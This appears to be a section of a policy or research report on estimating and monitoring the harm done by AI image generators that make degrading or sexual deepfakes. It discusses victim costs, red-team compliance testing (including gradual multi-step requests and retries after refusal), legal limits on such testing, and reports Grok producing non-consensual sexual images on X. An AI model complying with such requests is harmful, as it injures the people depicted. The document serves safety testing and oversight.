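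The Home Office total also leaves out the 24 girls who stopped posting. It includes £130 for precautions, but this covers things like alarms and security guards. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count changes in behaviour, such as taking a taxi home to avoid an attack, so their total excludes chilling effects.

### What victims pay and what the public would pay

Gann and Cohen's $3,113 is the best available academic estimate of what image-based abuse costs its victims directly. It consists of $1,234 in lost earnings and tuition fees, $748 for mental health care, $506 for other medical care and $624 for property, moving house and new devices or accounts. It excludes whatever insurers, relatives and public services paid.

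This figure is imprecise because it rests on only 132 victims, and the margin of error runs from $451 to $5,775. One victim lost $147,576, which is over a third of the total if the survey gave that person the same weight as the others. The figure also combines real and fake images, and doesn't distinguish fakes that people believed from those that nobody did.

Out-of-pocket costs understate the harm to people who have little to spend or to lose. Gann and Cohen estimated that victims of any of the three kinds of abuse lost $2,743 on average if they had been minors at the time and $9,799 if they had been adults. Children have no salary to lose, and their parents may pay for therapy, so the lower figure does not mean that they suffer less. Research on children is particularly scarce. ICMEC Australia's *Two page summary Costs of OCSEA report* (2024) reports that a search for studies on the costs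 of online child sexual exploitation found only two articles.

Gann and Cohen also asked how much respondents' households would pay for programmes that cut each kind of abuse by a quarter or a half. They multiplied the answers by the number of American households and divided by the number of cases prevented, which gave $4,311 per case of image-based abuse. They rightly distrust this figure. Respondents offered almost the same amount for each kind of abuse, between $75 and $83 a year. If people pay the same to halve a common crime and a rare one, the rare one will seem more costly per victim just because there are fewer victims to divide by.

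About 62% of respondents chose to pay nothing to reduce image-based abuse. Some said they couldn't afford higher taxes, and others said victims should be more careful. A price based on such answers is lower for victims whom the public blames, so it is a poor way to value the harm done to them.

### Court awards

A court award depends on what the law allows as well as on how much the person suffered. In Jerry Falwell's case against *Hustler*, the jury awarded $100,000 for distress and another $100,000 as punishment, but the Supreme Court overturned the whole award. Anyone who used awards as weights would have to leave out the punishment and then decide whether to count Falwell's distress as $100,000 or as zero.

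Awards also go only to people who sue, and few victims can identify the maker, pay a lawyer and face a public hearing. A schoolgirl whose classmate made the picture may win a judgment against a boy with no money. The 24 girls whom nobody depicted would probably have no claim. An average of published awards therefore mostly reflects cases where the victim had a strong claim and the defendant could pay.

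It makes sense to publish the profile first, and to add a price, along with the weights behind it, only if a decision needs one. For the school, the profile might report four excess cases of distress and 24 girls who stopped posting. The price might then be a health loss of £21,000 if the 24 are given no weight, or £84,000 if they are all afraid.

### Estimating harm before release

A company that is about to release an image generator has no victims to survey. It can still estimate the harm by multiplying a chain of quantities:

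H = R × c × r × v × u × d

Here R is the number of requests a year to degrade an identifiable person, c is the share of those requests the system complies with, r is the share of results in which people recognise the person, and v is the share of those results that anyone else sees. Since many images may show the same person, u converts the number of images into the number of different people depicted. d is the number of excess cases of distress per person depicted.

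Testers can measure compliance directly with a fixed set of requests. The set needs to cover mockery as well as sexual images, and include conversations that reach a degrading result in small steps. When Fontana and colleagues analysed the sexual images that Grok made on X, only 42.2% of the cases involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, while 60.4% involved making an outfit more revealing, and many involved both. A test of only requests to undress somebody would miss many of the other cases.

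If the system complies with 30 of 1,000 test requests, its compliance rate is 3%, give or take one percentage point. If it refuses all n requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 1,000 refusals that is 0.3%, or up to 3,000 images from a million requests. Users also retry after a refusal, and if each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

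To test recognisability, researchers can make unflattering but non-sexual pictures of adult volunteers, with their permission, and count how many of the volunteers' friends recognise them. An automatic score for facial similarity is a weaker substitute. *BODYBENCH* (2026), which tests ways to protect photographs from nudify software, notes that partly changing a person's identity does not reduce the harm in proportion. If everyone in a girl's class can tell that a picture is of her, a similarity score of 60% does not mean it does only 60% of the harm.

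Whether others see the result depends partly on the product's design. Fontana and colleagues write that making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the picture in private, and posting it somewhere. Grok combined them in a single public reply. If output is private by default and only a fifth of the pictures reach anyone else, the estimate falls by about four fifths. The number of people whose likeness was used without consent stays the same, so it needs its own line in the results.

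Expected use is harder to test. A developer can look at figures from similar products, but should check what they include. The figure of roughly 3% from Fontana and colleagues covers only requests that Grok fulfilled, so multiplying it by a compliance rate would count the refusals twice.

The table gives invented ranges for a product that posts its results publicly.

| Link | Low | High | Source of the estimate |
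|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading requests a year (R) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Similar products |
| Compliance (c) | 2% | 4% | Test of 1,000 requests |
| Recognisable results (r) | 60% | 90% | Volunteers' friends |
| Seen by others (v) | 90% | 100% | Product design |
| Different people per image (u) | 0.1 | 0.5 | Similar products |
| Excess distress per person (d) | 1 in 12 | 7 in 12 | The school |

Multiplying all the low values gives nine excess cases of distress a year, and multiplying all the high ones gives 10,500. That range is too wide to be useful, but it is also unlikely that every link is at the same extreme. If the links are independent and each range is equally cautious, the high end of the combined range is about

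W = exp(√[(ln w₁)² + (ln w₂)² + … + (ln w₆)²])

times the low end, where each w is the high value of one link divided by its low value. Here W is about 34, and the combined range runs from roughly 50 to 1,800 cases.

The formula also shows where better evidence would help. Knowing the number of requests would reduce W from 34 to 14, while establishing the compliance rate exactly would reduce it only to 31. Companies probably put most of their effort into measuring refusals, which are easy to test, but in this example the refusal rate is already one of the better-known quantities.

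The weakest evidence is for the last link, distress per person. The number of requests has a wider range in the table, but the company can count requests within weeks of release. The range for distress reflects only chance variation at one invented school, and leaves out the bigger uncertainty about whether adults depicted on a social network react as pupils do. No published study has compared people depicted in openly fake images with similar people who were not, so a real company would have little better evidence to use.

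Chilling effects don't fit into this chain. At the school, two girls stopped posting for every girl depicted, but that doesn't mean 10,000 depicted people would silence 20,000 others, because one well-publicised case may frighten more people than a thousand obscure ones. A developer can estimate the loss in a few scenarios, such as a quiet release and a scandal on the scale of the Grok images. Reputational harm also needs a separate estimate, based on how viewers treat the person depicted.

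### Legal limits on testing

A tester can't simply ask the system for a sexual picture of a real woman, because in the United Kingdom the request alone can be a crime, even if the system refuses. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create an explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, or to request one. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a further offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool that can generate purported intimate images of a person, which concerns the developer as well as the tester.

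In November 2025 the UK government proposed a legal defence for people who test whether AI models can produce extreme pornography, intimate images of people who have not consented, or sexual images of children (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology firms and child safety charities could become "authorised testers". Before relying on such a defence, testers would need to check that it is in force and covers them, and those in other countries would need advice on their own laws.

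Much of the test can avoid the problem. For mockery and other non-sexual humiliation, testers can use the faces of adults who have agreed to it. For sexual images of adults, they can use invented faces, if the law and the company's rules allow, or volunteers who have explicitly consented to that use, with the output stored securely and deleted afterwards. Invented faces show whether the system makes sexual images, but not whether it would refuse to make them of a celebrity it recognises, so the compliance rate for real people remains partly a guess.

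These methods cannot be used for children. Using an invented child does not make a test lawful in Britain or the United States, because their laws also cover non-photographic images. A parent's consent does not make it lawful either. Companies without authorisation should leave such tests to bodies that have it. They should check, by lawful means, whether their filters recognise when a person in an ordinary photograph looks under 18.

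### What to monitor after release

After release, a company can replace its guesses with counts. Every week, it should record how many requests were meant to degrade an identifiable person, how many of those succeeded, how many people saw the results, and how many different people were shown in them. It can count the people shown through victims' reports, without running face recognition on everybody.

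Suppose the first month brings 30,000 such requests, of which 900 succeed. At that rate there will be 360,000 requests and 10,800 images a year. Using these figures in the chain narrows the estimate from 50–1,800 excess cases of distress to about 100–1,300. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how the people depicted react, which server logs don't record. The company could ask people who report an image whether independent researchers may contact them, and the researchers could compare their distress with that of similar people. Those who report are probably more distressed than those who never learn of the image, so the researchers shouldn't apply their average to everyone depicted.

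Removal times are easier to record and may soon matter legally. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* describes an amendment that the British government announced in February 2026. It would require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report or risk a fine of up to 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue. Victims would need to report an image only once, so a company should also track how often copies reappear. Outsiders can check some of this. In an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, X removed none of the non-consensual sexual images reported to it as such within three weeks, but it removed images quickly after copyright complaints.

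A rise in reports may mean more abuse, or that the reporting button has become easier to find. A fall may mean that victims have given up on reporting. The company should therefore also check a random sample of its own output every week, using the same definition it used before release, and have a second person review some of the decisions.

To measure chilling effects, a platform can publish weekly counts of the women and men who post photographs, starting well before the release so that researchers have a baseline. A company that sells its image generator to other platforms will have to ask them for these figures, preferably in the contract.

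It also helps to decide before release what the company will do if the numbers are bad. It might commit to making all results private if more than 200 degrading requests succeed in a week, and to switching off edits of real people if more than 500 do. In the example, 900 requests succeeded in the first month, or about 210 a week, so the company would already have made all results private.
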